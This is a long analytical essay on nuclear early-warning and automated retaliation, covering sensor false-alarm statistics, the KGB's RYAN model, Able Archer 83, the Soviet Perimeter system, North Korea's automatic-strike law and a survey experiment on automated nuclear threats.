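If a second sensor of the same quality is added, and its errors are independent of the first's, it will also give a false alarm on only one in a thousand of the days when the first does. Over a million days, there would be about one false double alarm and about one real attack, so when both sensors give an alarm, the probability of an attack is about 50%.

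Small changes to the example make a large difference:

| Situation | Probability of an attack |
|---|---|
| One alarm | 0.1% |
| One alarm, from a sensor with a tenth as many false alarms | 1% |
| One alarm, while an equally good independent sensor stays silent | 0.001% |
| Two alarms from independent sensors | 50% |
| Two alarms, if 1% of false alarms have a cause that affects both sensors | 8% |
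| One alarm, on a day when the chance of attack is already one in a thousand | 50% |

A state that fields one unproven sensor is at best in the position shown in the top row, because it doesn't yet know the false-alarm rate. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) notes that false alarms are more common early in the life of a new warning system. To be 95% confident that a sensor gives false alarms on fewer than one day in a thousand, engineers would need about 3,000 consecutive days without one, or more than eight years. Oko had been on combat duty for less than two years. Even eight years without a false alarm might provide little evidence about a fault that appears only when the sun, clouds and a satellite line up near an equinox.

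An unproven sensor can still be useful if nobody treats its alarm alone as sufficient evidence of an attack. In a 2001 study for the Cato Institute, Geoffrey Forden counts four false alerts in which satellites played a major part. In three of them, satellite data reassured leaders that no attack was under way when other systems indicated one. The satellites caused the alarm only in 1983. A sensor used to rule out an attack most needs a high detection rate, which engineers can check against ordinary rocket launches. They can therefore trust it in that role years before they know how often it will raise a false alarm.

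The usual remedy, as described by RAND, an American research institute, is to check whether both satellites and radar detect an event that resembles a launch. The 8% row shows how fragile this remedy is. If one false alarm in a hundred has a shared cause, most of the benefit of the extra sensor disappears. Software that interprets the data from both sensors could easily become such a cause. With AI, the problem would be harder to spot because the reasoning is hidden, which *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) also warns about. In the American case of 1980, a failed computer chip made the displays show random numbers of attacking missiles, but officers could check the raw sensor data, where they found no launches.

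As the bottom row of the table shows, a leader who already believes the chance of attack that day is one in a thousand would put the chance that an alarm is real at about 50%. On a quiet day, the same alarm would mean almost nothing. If the leader's initial estimate is wrong, the conclusion will be wrong too. How Soviet leaders interpreted a satellite warning therefore depended partly on how likely they already thought an attack was, and RYAN was supposed to provide that estimate.

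### A score for the balance of power

RYAN, also written VRYAN, is a Russian acronym for a surprise nuclear missile attack. The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, used the name for a computer model that it began operating in 1979. From 1981, the name also covered a worldwide search for warning signs. Most public information about the model comes from the advisory board's report, which was top secret until 2015 and still has many passages blacked out.

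The model compared the overall strength of the two superpowers. Its database held 40,000 weighted items. The board did not know what the individual items were, but they reportedly covered the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts considered decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce and currency reserves.

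The program used all this to calculate a score for Soviet power, with American power fixed at 100. The experts thought that the Soviet Union would be safe from an American first strike at 60, though they preferred 70, and dangerously inferior below 40. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. The Politburo, the committee that ruled the country, reportedly received the results monthly.

The model was weakest in turning its score into a forecast. It measured relative power, and KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack if its lead became decisive. They had no record of nuclear attacks to test that assumption against. CIA (1997), in a study of the war scare, concludes that memories of a conventional attack, Germany's surprise invasion in 1941, influenced both RYAN and the wider Soviet sense of threat.

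The score may have been roughly right. The Soviet economy was falling behind, and American simulations that approximated the model suggested that after a surprise attack the Soviet Union could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads its war plans required. But an American president would still have had to expect about 1,500 warheads in retaliation. Soviet inferiority on the KGB's scale was therefore poor evidence that an attack was coming, even if every number in the database was correct.

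Nobody outside the Politburo knows how much its members relied on the model, and the board says the model's effect on their thinking "is not clear". The board suspects that it appealed to them because nearly all had trained as engineers, and a single figure made a confusing situation look measurable. If so, the Soviet Union's top leaders were showing automation bias. However, the board found no link between the score and military plans, and no evidence of contingency plans for a low result. One heavily censored passage contains a claim that the Soviet Union would attack within weeks of the score dropping below 40. The claim deserves little weight because its source is blacked out and no such plan has emerged.

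### How the search for evidence produced it

In the spring of 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference of its officers that the new American administration was preparing for war. He set up an institute within the KGB to plan the search for warning signs, and told it to have instructions for KGB stations abroad ready by November. Its staff asked for more time but did not get it. Some officers in the field reportedly felt that the short, arbitrary deadlines led to poorly conceived instructions.

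This is better evidence of harmful haste than anything in the public history of Oko. Officials cut short work on a warning system, over the objections of the people doing it, because of what they believed a rival was doing. But the evidence is second-hand, and the hurried work was a list of questions for spies, so it supports the claim about safety standards only by analogy.

The RYAN questions covered military bases and government plans, and movements of gold, jewellery and rare paintings. Officers in London had instructions to watch banks, slaughterhouses and post offices, and to report on blood drives, which might mean that a government expected casualties. In February 1983 Moscow ordered its stations in NATO countries to report every two weeks, even if they had learned nothing new.

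None of the London officers who worked on political reporting for RYAN believed that an attack was imminent, and two told their chief that Moscow was mistaken. They sent material anyway, because Moscow demanded it. In March 1984 the London station forwarded a British newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". A junior officer sent another urgent message after listening to a BBC report. The station also passed on a story about a local campaign for blood donors, which headquarters praised as especially interesting.

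The stations sent their reports to Moscow without context and usually without naming a source, so analysts there had little chance of recognising a newspaper story. Shanahan fears that a president's advisers might similarly fail to recognise a language model's work. To the Moscow analysts, the reports seemed to confirm the danger. Headquarters then asked for more, and the stations looked harder for things to send. Officers at the London station suspected that their own alarmist reports had partly caused Moscow's fear.

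As in the alarm example, a sign is evidence of an attack only if it is more likely before an attack than at other times. Britain has blood drives in peacetime, so a report of one should barely have changed anyone's estimate of the risk. Several reports based on press coverage of the same missiles are not independent, so the later ones add little to the first. Honest reports that nothing had happened would have been evidence against an attack, and the fortnightly schedule could have supplied many of them. But officers in London often missed the deadlines, and headquarters praised alarming news.

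Some of the alarming material came from outside the KGB. The FBI noted that some double agents working for the United States had passed on documents about military programmes that could suggest preparations for a first strike. According to the CIA study, the KGB also neglected its normal precautions in collecting warning intelligence and relied heavily on the East German services.

### Able Archer 83

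From 7 to 11 November 1983, six weeks after Petrov's alarm, NATO held Able Archer, its annual exercise in the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. That year's exercise included new communication procedures and a simulated move from normal readiness through several stages of alert. Some American aircraft also taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

The Soviet response to the exercise was larger than in earlier years. Soviet forces flew more than 36 intelligence missions and put aircraft in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. Helicopters moved nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. Nearly all other flights stopped from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible available for combat. On 8 or 9 November Moscow told its KGB stations in western Europe to check for signs of an impending attack. The alert apparently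 ended by 11 November, when the exercise ended.

The advisory board read hundreds of documents and held more than 75 interviews. It concluded that Soviet leaders had been genuinely worried and that the United States might have unintentionally put relations "on a hair trigger". The National Security Archive (2015), which spent 12 years getting the report released, regards the report as proof that the war scare was real.

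Others disagreed at the time, and some still do. In December 1983 a CIA analysis judged that Moscow was "playing up" the danger and expected no military confrontation soon. Two American intelligence estimates in 1984 dismissed the Soviet statements as propaganda. More recently, historians such as Simon Miles have doubted that the scare was as severe as the popular story suggests. The board's own report contains some of the best evidence for doubt. American intelligence saw no large-scale mobilisation, which most analysts would have expected before a Soviet attack on NATO, and the KGB officers closest to the supposed threat did not believe in it. According to the CIA study, the Soviet government also exploited the scare for political purposes at home.

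The board's best reply is that Soviet commanders ordered many of their precautions in secret and tried to hide them from American intelligence, which would have defeated the purpose of propaganda. This is a strong argument against the view that the Soviet alarm was all propaganda, but it doesn't show that anyone was close to launching. A cautious military would also take secret precautions if it thought an attack unlikely but could not rule one out, and the board itself admits that the depth of the concern is hard to gauge. One of its important sources, the defector Oleg Gordievsky, had been second in command of the KGB's London station, so he was better placed to know what Moscow was asking for than what the Politburo believed.

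Some Soviet leaders were probably frightened and took real precautions, but there is still little evidence that Able Archer nearly led to nuclear war. Even this modest reading supports the claim that opacity adds risk, because Soviet forces raised their alert level partly over a mistaken suspicion about what NATO was doing. However, the Soviets misjudged American intentions, not the workings of an American warning system.

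Warsaw Pact sources made matters worse by overestimating the range of the Pershing II missiles that NATO was about to deploy in West Germany. They put it at 2,500 kilometres, but it was 1,800, too short to reach Moscow from the planned sites. Soviet planners therefore expected perhaps eight minutes' warning of an attack on the capital, less than they had before they built the satellites. Only a few old men could order retaliation, and Andropov, who now led the country, was gravely ill. The fear of losing them all in a first strike also led the Soviet Union to develop Perimeter, a system for retaliating after such an attack.

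The Americans were no better informed about Soviet fears. The officers in charge of Able Archer saw signs that parts of the Soviet forces were moving to an unusual level of alert, but nobody had told them what these might mean. They did nothing. The board thought this was the right decision and that they had made it by instinct.

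## Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliation after a decapitating strike

Perimeter, which went on duty in January 1985, gave the Soviet Union a way to order nuclear retaliation even if an attack had killed its leaders and destroyed the General Staff, the headquarters of its armed forces. Soviet planners feared that such an attack would also cut the normal links to the missile crews, so they arranged for rockets to transmit the order by radio. The name Perimeter strictly refers to those rockets and their radio equipment, but most writers also use it, or the nickname Dead Hand, for the whole system that let officers order a strike without the leadership.

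### From warning to launch

In peacetime, Soviet nuclear forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes the steps that would have enabled them to do so. After a warning of attack, the duty officer at the General Staff would set up a conference call, which probably had to include the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed to act, they would use the terminals in their "nuclear suitcases" to send a preliminary command. This command opened the channels needed for a launch order and gave at least one reserve command post permission to issue that order under certain conditions.

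The preliminary command did not launch any weapons, so the leaders could send it before they were sure of an attack. The General Staff would then wait for proof, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If the leaders were still alive, they would decide whether to retaliate, and they might choose not to after a single explosion that looked accidental.

The reserve post could act alone only if it had confirmation of nuclear explosions and had lost contact with both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post. It would then send a launch order to the command rockets, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) reports that the signal went out through a buried low-frequency antenna and could reach rockets 600 miles away. Each rocket would fly over the country's missile fields for about 30 minutes, broadcasting the order to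 fire. Any surviving missiles would launch without any action by their crews.

Soviet forces rehearsed a Perimeter launch on 13 November 1984. In Blair's account, a radio station near Moscow sent the order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket relayed it to an intercontinental missile in Kazakhstan, and the missile flew to a test range on the Kamchatka peninsula.

### How much the officers decided

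Specialists broadly agree about the rockets and the silos, but they have disagreed about the bunker. Blair wrote in 1993 that a small team had to be present only to carry out "certain mechanical procedures", and that everything else was automatic. His source was Valery Yarynich, a colonel who had worked on Soviet nuclear command. Yarynich later explained that people in the protected post still made the final decision, according to Khodorkovsky (2026), in *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?*

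The best evidence about a fully automatic version is an internal document from 1985, which Podvig made public in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006). In it, Oleg Belyakov, who ran the Communist Party's department for military industry, complained that a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory system had not received enough attention. The top command would have switched the system on in a crisis. Podvig concludes that the idea lacked support and that the Soviet Union never ran its command system this way. He is probably right, since Belyakov had little reason to lobby for something that already existed. The common claim that Soviet leaders considered full automation and rejected it goes slightly beyond the evidence, because Belyakov complained only that the proposal had been neglected.

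Podvig has changed his account of what the equipment could do. In 2006 he told a reader that Perimeter had no automatic response, but in *Is the Dead Hand back?* (2026) he writes that the capability for an automatic mode existed in the 1980s. The two statements are consistent if the equipment could have issued the order without an officer but Soviet leaders never set it to do so. Nobody outside the system knows how much freedom the officers had to refuse.

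Podvig doubts that the officers matter much. If they are instructed to launch when certain conditions are met, he asks, does it matter whether a person turns the key on seeing a red light or the signal turns it directly? Khodorkovsky thinks it matters enormously, because a person can hesitate and check again.

An incident that Khodorkovsky dates to the 1970s gives his view some support. The command centre of the Soviet rocket forces sent out a preliminary command by mistake. Only one missile division followed the procedure and raised its readiness, while the others recognised the error. However, those commanders were working in peacetime and had no other sign of war. An officer whose instruments show nuclear explosions and whose lines to Moscow are dead would have far less reason to doubt. People in the bunker might well catch a faulty sensor, but they would be much less likely to notice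 that a real explosion was not caused by an American attack.

### Why the Soviet Union built it

Fear of decapitation explains much of the programme. That fear is usually blamed on the American Pershing II missiles, but they came too late to have started the programme. Work on Perimeter began in the 1970s. The designers had finished the command rocket by March 1982, according to Military Review's *System "Perimeter"*, and the first Pershings reached West Germany at the end of 1983.

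The older reason for Perimeter was the Soviet strategy of absorbing an attack and then retaliating. A government commission recommended this strategy in the second half of the 1960s, after rival missile designers disagreed about how the Soviet Union should fight a nuclear war. Soviet planners also considered launch on warning, but rejected it because American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos, and Soviet radars could not detect an attack early enough to leave much time for a decision. Retaliating late works only if someone survives to give the order and the order gets through, so the strategy needed something like Perimeter from the start, and the Pershings made that need more urgent.

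American weapons therefore shaped Perimeter, but there is little sign that the Soviet Union was trying to match American automation. The United States had put radio transmitters on some of its missiles in the 1960s, though it is unclear whether Soviet designers got the idea from them. Both countries feared a decapitating strike, but Blair reports that the Americans relied less on machinery than the Soviets did and more on giving senior commanders advance authority to retaliate if they lost contact with Washington and saw signs of nuclear explosions. These arrangements lasted from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s.

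The programme also does not look rushed. Podvig describes the design of the Soviet command system as "very deliberative". The designers set a target that the chance of an unauthorised launch should be no greater than that of a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Asteroids big enough to threaten civilisation hit Earth roughly once in several hundred thousand years.

This counts against the claim that competition lowers safety standards, although the evidence comes from a 2002 interview with a Soviet veteran. No test could confirm a rate that low. The target also covered only unauthorised launches, although an authorised launch based on false information was probably the greater danger.

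### Time to wait, or another way to fail

Perimeter's defenders argue that it made nuclear war less likely by restraining Soviet leaders. Yarynich and another veteran of the programme, Zheleznyakov, made this case to *Wired* in 2009, in an article quoted by WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*. A leader who received a warning like the one in September 1983 could send Perimeter's preliminary command and wait for proof. Without that option, the leader might have had to choose within minutes between launching and perhaps losing the ability to retaliate.

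A simple calculation shows the effect. Let p be the probability that the attack is real and q the chance that retaliation would still happen if the leader waits. Suppose the leader cares as much about retaliating against a real attack as about avoiding a war started by mistake. Launching early then makes sense only if

p × (1 − q) > 1 − p

If q, the chance of retaliating later, is 20%, the leader should launch once the attack seems more than 56% likely. If Perimeter raises q to 90%, the leader should wait unless the attack seems at least 91% likely. These numbers are invented, and most leaders would presumably care more about avoiding a mistaken launch. But however much weight a leader gives to that mistake, a better chance of retaliating later means the leader should be more certain of an attack before launching.

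Soviet planners also did not need many of their weapons to survive an attack. Podvig cites a document in which the military expected only about 15% of its mobile launchers to survive but thought these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

The argument is weaker as an account of what leaders do. Russia has kept the option of launching on warning despite having Perimeter. Its 2020 nuclear doctrine allows the use of nuclear weapons once there is reliable data that ballistic missiles are attacking the country, and a 2024 revision extends this to a massive launch of aircraft and other aerospace weapons. Podvig suspects that these passages are partly meant to keep an attacker guessing, and that Russia still prefers to wait.

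Critics reply that Perimeter also created a new way for a war to start by accident. Its conditions are that the leaders have sent the preliminary command, nuclear explosions have occurred and contact with Moscow has been lost. A single nuclear explosion in Moscow, even an accidental one, could meet the last two. Soviet leaders might have forgiven an accident elsewhere, but this one would have killed the people best placed to recognise it as an accident.

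Contact can also fail for ordinary reasons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* reports that the central command system sometimes dropped into a neutral state in which it could not send commands. Some missile units also wrongly reported that they were in combat mode, though the main system could block an accidental launch. Without nuclear explosions, faults like these could not have triggered Perimeter, but they would have removed one of its safeguards.

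The preliminary command is the most important of those safeguards, because the reserve post can do nothing unless leaders send it. Blair thought nobody could know the risk of an accidental launch, but that it clearly rose in a crisis, when leaders are most likely to send the command. Belyakov's proposal would have been far worse on this point, because the system would have turned on at the start of a crisis and perhaps stayed on for weeks, with no officer to question the result.

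The stabilising argument is probably the stronger one for the version that the Soviet Union seems to have run, which had officers in the bunker and normally held back the preliminary command until there was a warning of attack. The realistic alternative was to rely on satellites that had recently registered sunlight as missiles. A fully automatic version that ran throughout a crisis would lose much of this advantage.

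### A secret deterrent

Perimeter's guarantee of retaliation could deter an American president from striking the Soviet leadership only if he knew about it. The title character of Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove* makes the same point about a secret Soviet doomsday machine. Belyakov evidently saw the problem, because he added that the automatic system should come "with a notification to the adversary". Moscow never notified Washington, and Podvig says that it did not even try to explain that its command procedures were built around delayed retaliation.

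One explanation for the secrecy is that a system intended to restrain Soviet leaders could work without the Americans knowing about it. This explanation is incomplete, since publicity would have let the system deter the Americans as well. Moscow may also have worried that the United States would find and target the bunkers and radio stations, or it may have expected Washington not to believe an announcement. American officials were sceptical when the Soviet Union pledged in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first. No public document establishes the reason, and the Soviet habit of secrecy may explain as much as any strategy.

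American intelligence tracked the two missiles fired 40 minutes apart in the 1984 rehearsal, but the test seemed unremarkable. Officials in Washington had made a larger mistake in reading the Soviet missile programme of the 1970s as an attempt to gain the ability to strike first. After the Cold War, analysts at the American contractor BDM compared such judgements with interviews of former Soviet officials. They found that the Americans had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how far Soviet leaders were deterred, according to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*.

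Opacity about Perimeter could have been disastrous if an American leader had believed that killing the Politburo would prevent retaliation. No dangerous decision is known to have resulted from ignorance of the system, so Perimeter is weaker evidence of the dangers of opacity than the Soviet alert during Able Archer.

Blair gave the first detailed public account of Perimeter in *The New York Times* in October 1993. American officials had confirmed key details to him, so at least some people in Washington knew of the system by then. The public had largely forgotten it by September 2009, when *Wired* and David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* described it again. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) called the *Wired* article a "public unveiling", and an interviewer on the American radio station KPBS (2009) said that few people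 had known of the system until recently.

### Perimeter today

Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's rocket forces, said in 2011 that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty. In September 2026, Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) drew new attention to it. Danwatch, a Danish investigative outlet, worked with *The Sunday Times* and the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group founded by the exiled Kremlin opponent Khodorkovsky. Their material included more than two million documents on Russian military purchases. From 2018 to 2024, the army's purchases for a command bunker inside a mountain in the Urals included more than 600 kilometres of electric cable and enough steel to build three Eiffel Towers.

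The documents are strong evidence of a large building project, but "reactivated" is almost certainly the wrong word. Podvig argues that Russia never switched the system off. He cites a chronology of the bunker, also found by the Dossier Center, which shows that construction began in 1982 and that the site has been operating for some time. The bunker is one of many reserve command posts, and he sees no sign that the work has changed how Russian nuclear command operates.

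The motive for the upgrade is less clear. Esina (2026) repeated the Western findings in the Russian government newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* and quoted two outside experts. The American scholar Jeffrey Lewis thought Russia was worried about growing American capabilities, and a Norwegian specialist mentioned the American use of bunker-busting bombs in Iran. That bombing took place in June 2025, after the documented purchases, so it cannot explain them. Lewis may be right, but Podvig regards a command system that can survive an attack as a normal part of any nuclear force.

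Viktor Khalin, a retired major general, helped to develop Perimeter and returned in the mid-2000s to work on a new control component. He wrote in a newspaper for missile veterans that Russia could now retaliate in both "automated" and "automatic" modes. Khodorkovsky takes this to mean that, once leaders have activated the automatic mode, no officer has to approve the launch. Khalin was in a position to know what the equipment can do, but his statement doesn't show that anyone has used the automatic mode or plans to. The capability also may not be new, since Podvig thinks it dates from the 1980s.

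Russian politicians now use Perimeter as a public threat. During an online quarrel with President Trump on 31 July 2025, Dmitry Medvedev, a former president who is deputy head of Russia's Security Council, reminded him how dangerous the "dead hand" could be. The next day Trump said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to "the appropriate regions", without saying whether they were nuclear-armed or only nuclear-powered. The Kremlin played this down, noting that American submarines were always on patrol. Trump was responding to Medvedev's statements in general, and it is not clear that any submarine changed course. Still, a vague reference to automated retaliation was followed by a show of force, which a deterrent is supposed to discourage.

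### Is there AI in Russian nuclear command?

There is no good public evidence that Russia uses machine learning to assess a nuclear attack or order retaliation. Khalin's automatic mode would not need it. A system that launches once it has received a preliminary command, detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with Moscow follows a fixed rule, which engineers could implement with 1980s electronics.

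Podvig is more concerned about automation at an earlier stage, when computers assess the warning data and leaders decide whether to send the preliminary command. He says these steps are already automated. If Russia added machine learning there, outsiders might not be able to detect it from purchase records like those that exposed the work on the Urals bunker.

The Russian nuclear project that most clearly depends on autonomy is Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. It would have to navigate for long periods with little or no radio contact. Because the torpedo would operate autonomously only after someone had decided to use it, it offers little evidence about Russian nuclear command.

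### North Korea's automatic retaliation

North Korea made its version public in a law of September 2022. Under the law, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately" if an attack by hostile forces endangers the command system of its nuclear forces. In 2026 The News' *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed* and Fox News' *North Korea updates constitution to require automatic nuclear strike* presented the clause as new, but it dated from 2022.

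North Korea's parliament amended the constitution in March 2026. The government posted the full text online in November, confirming earlier reports (Reddy 2026, *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim's expanded powers*). Article 89 now gives command of the nuclear forces to the office Kim Jong Un holds and allows him to delegate the authority to use them. The 2023 version of the article mentioned only the armed forces in general, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's constitutional amendments cement the regime's strategic posture*.

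38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) says that authority to order a counterstrike could pass to a nuclear forces command, and that North Korea's system very probably already worked this way. If so, "automatically" probably means that officers have standing orders to retaliate if Kim is dead or cut off. Nothing public suggests that a machine would give the order.

The trigger in the North Korean law is more worrying than the word "automatically". Perimeter requires nuclear explosions, but the law requires only an attack that endangers the command system, which a conventional air raid could do. North Korea also has no satellites to warn it of missile launches, so its officers might have to judge the danger from very little information. Perimeter gives leaders a reason to wait, while this law could push officers to fire before they know what is happening. The wording may be partly bluff, since it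 is easy to publish a frightening threat, but an attacker could not safely assume so.

Andrei Lankov, a historian of Korea quoted by The News, calls the American and Israeli attacks that killed much of Iran's leadership in 2026 a "wake-up call" for North Korea. The attacks may explain the renewed emphasis, but the clause was written more than three years earlier. South Korea's openly discussed plans to strike the North's leadership in a war explain it better. Deciding who may fire has also become a bigger problem as the arsenal has grown. *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (Han, 2026) puts it at 60 to 100 weapons. North Korea now practises tactical nuclear strikes on South Korean airbases, ports and command posts, and short-range weapons of this kind are harder for one man to control if he can no longer communicate with his forces.

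## A survey experiment on nuclear threats backed by automated launch

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, and North Korea passed its law, to ensure retaliation after an attack on the leadership. A state might also automate nuclear launch to frighten its rivals into giving way. There is no historical case of this to study, so Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, surveyed British members of parliament and the British public. They asked how respondents would react if Russia invaded Estonia and left a computer to decide whether to fire nuclear weapons at NATO. The results suggest that automation can make a nuclear threat somewhat more effective, but they are inconsistent and provide little evidence about whether a government would take the risk.

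### Why people might believe a machine

A threat to use nuclear weapons against a country that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be close to suicide. The threat is most believable when a state's survival is at stake, and much less so when the state is trying to keep territory it has just seized. The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, whose work Schwartz and Horowitz cite, found little evidence that nuclear weapons are useful for anything beyond self-defence.

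A computer might get around this problem, since the risk of retaliation won't deter it unless someone programs it to take that risk into account. A leader who gives it the launch decision is like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car, so that the other driver has to swerve.

The economist Thomas Schelling worked out much of this logic in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. Schelling (1980) distinguishes a firm commitment, in which a state proves that it would have to act, from a "threat that leaves something to chance", in which even the state making the threat cannot be sure what will happen. For example, if one person in a rowing boat threatens to drown both unless the other rows, the other won't believe it. Rocking the boat until the other rows is more persuasive, because the boat could tip over by accident.

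Schelling's ideal version is a black box containing a roulette wheel. The wheel spins each day, with a known small chance of starting total war, and its owner cannot stop it until the enemy complies. The daily risk has to be small, or the war may start before the enemy has time to give in. At a risk of 1% a week, the chance of war is about 4% after a month and 41% after a year.

The automated system in the surveys is mostly a firm commitment, because it is supposed to fire only if NATO intervenes. It also leaves something to chance, because it might misread its sensors and fire when NATO has done nothing.

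### The three surveys

The scenario is set in 2030. The war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russian troops have invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain is bound by treaty to help defend. The scenario has some basis in recent events, since American intelligence agencies at one point put the chance of Russian nuclear use as high as 50% if Russia's lines in southern Ukraine collapsed.

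There were three versions of Putin's threat. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of the paper, give the fullest account of how they used them:

- In the ambiguous version, Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia, and adds that Russian radars and satellites could detect it. He does not mention nuclear weapons.
- In the ordinary explicit version, he says that Russia will immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign of such an attack. British and American intelligence confirm that he has given the order.
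- In the automated version, he makes the same explicit threat but announces that Russia's AI systems will launch the weapon if its early-warning systems detect the attack. British and American intelligence confirm that the system is switched on.

The first survey, in September 2023, had 800 participants from the general public. All of them read the ambiguous threat and answered questions about it. Half then read the ordinary explicit threat, the other half read the automated one, and everyone answered the questions again.

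In February 2024, Schwartz and Horowitz recruited about 1,060 people for a second survey. It left out the first survey's statements that either Putin or a computer "would make the final decision", because a real system might well let humans override it.

The third survey, in October 2024, used the softer wording with 117 MPs. Because the sample was small, Schwartz and Horowitz showed every MP all three threats, with the two explicit ones in random order. This design makes small differences easier to detect, but it also helps respondents guess what the researchers are looking for. Schwartz and Horowitz cite other research suggesting that such guesses rarely change the results much.

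Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO intervened, and the chance that it would use one by mistake even if NATO did not intervene. They also rated their support for a British intervention on a seven-point scale. Respondents in the public samples also answered questions about military spending, how threatening Russia seemed and whether Britain should give up its nuclear weapons.

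### What automation added

The table compares the automated threat with the ordinary explicit one. Each p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if automation had no effect.

| Outcome | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chance of nuclear use if NATO intervenes | 12.3 points higher (p < .001) | Significantly higher | 0.6 points higher, not significant |
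| Reluctance to intervene | Higher (p < .05) | Higher, but not significant | Support for intervening 9 points lower (p ≈ .02) |
| Expected chance of a nuclear accident | Over 13 points higher (p < .01) | Significantly higher | 1.6 points higher, not significant |

In both public surveys, automation made the threat more believable, but it clearly made people more willing to back down only in the first. In that survey, 20% strongly opposed intervening after the automated threat, compared with 10.9% after the ordinary one. The MPs, by contrast, put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% after either threat, but fewer of them would intervene after the automated one.

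Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that the evidence is "somewhat inconsistent". The result for MPs is also imprecise. The 9-point difference among 117 MPs is a net change of about ten people, and the reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of very roughly 1 to 17 points.

The paper offers two plausible explanations for the MPs' answers, though the survey tested neither. MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, and so more anxious to avoid the worst outcome. They may also have thought that voters would more easily forgive them for backing down from an unprecedented kind of threat.

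The answers about accidents are a problem for the theory. In the first survey, automation raised the expected risk of a mistaken launch by about the same amount whether NATO intervened or stayed out. Intervening therefore added no more danger than it would have without automation, and a purely rational respondent would have had no new reason to hold back. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident might persuade a target to give in. That would make sense if giving in got the system switched off, as it does with Schelling's black box, but Putin's threat in the survey includes no such promise. Some respondents may just have found the situation more frightening. In the first survey, the threat's greater credibility explained only a little over a quarter of automation's effect on willingness to intervene.

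Much of the benefit to Russia came from making the threat explicit. In the first survey, 35% of respondents thought nuclear use more likely than not after the ambiguous threat, compared with 56% after an explicit threat, automated or not, and support for intervening fell from 54% to 45%. Among MPs, an explicit threat raised average opposition to intervening by 0.39 points on the seven-point scale, and automating it added another 0.18, so a Russian leader could have had most of the effect on MPs without automating launch.

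### Would a government do it?

The surveys measured how the targets of a threat react, but did not cover the people who would have to build such a system, switch it on and live with the danger. A leader considering such a system would face at least three difficulties that the scenario removes or minimizes.

The first difficulty is proving that the threat is automated. Every respondent who read the automated threat also read that Western intelligence had confirmed it, but a real state would have to convince its target. Schwartz and Horowitz concede in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) that this would be very hard. No state would hand over its source code, because the enemy might find a weakness in it, and if automated threats work, states have a reason to bluff about having them. A state could stage a test or stake its reputation on a public announcement. But a test would show only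 that a computer can launch a missile, and the target would also need to believe that nobody could overrule the computer during a crisis.

Schwartz and Horowitz think the target need not be certain that the system is real, and that a reasonable chance might be enough. They may be right, but their surveys support this only weakly because the researchers never varied how sure respondents could be. If the effect on MPs shrank in proportion to how likely they thought the system was to be real, a one-in-three chance would reduce the effect from 9 points to 3.

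Another difficulty is that leaders don't like giving up control, for good reason. Lindsay (2020) points out that weapons that fire automatically are more likely to be used inadvertently. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of an automated American missile-defence system that shot down a British plane during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, killing both people on board. Its operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it. The system in the Estonia scenario would similarly have to tell a NATO attack from other military flights in crowded skies. Perimeter, by contrast, waited for nuclear explosions, which are much harder to mistake for something else.

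Some leaders might accept the risk anyway. Schwartz and Horowitz mention leaders who are losing a war and see no other way out, and autocrats who don't trust their own officers. Such an autocrat might even consider a machine safer.

The target may also respond by arming itself. In the first survey, explicit threats made people more willing to raise defence spending significantly, and less willing to give up British nuclear weapons, than the ambiguous threat did. Automation had no significant further effect on either, perhaps because an explicit nuclear threat had already alarmed most people about as much as it could. A leader who was going to make an explicit threat anyway would therefore lose little more support abroad by automating it. Most leaders prefer to stay vague, however, and they would lose more. Rearmament would also take years, while a crisis over Estonia might last weeks.

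The surveys therefore show that coercion is a possible motive for automation, separate from surviving an attack. It is probably a weak motive for most governments. Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but modest" and expect most leaders to refuse to build such systems. They suggest that their findings could encourage some states to do so "just as the Soviets did", but Moscow kept its system, Perimeter, secret, so it is a poor precedent for coercion.

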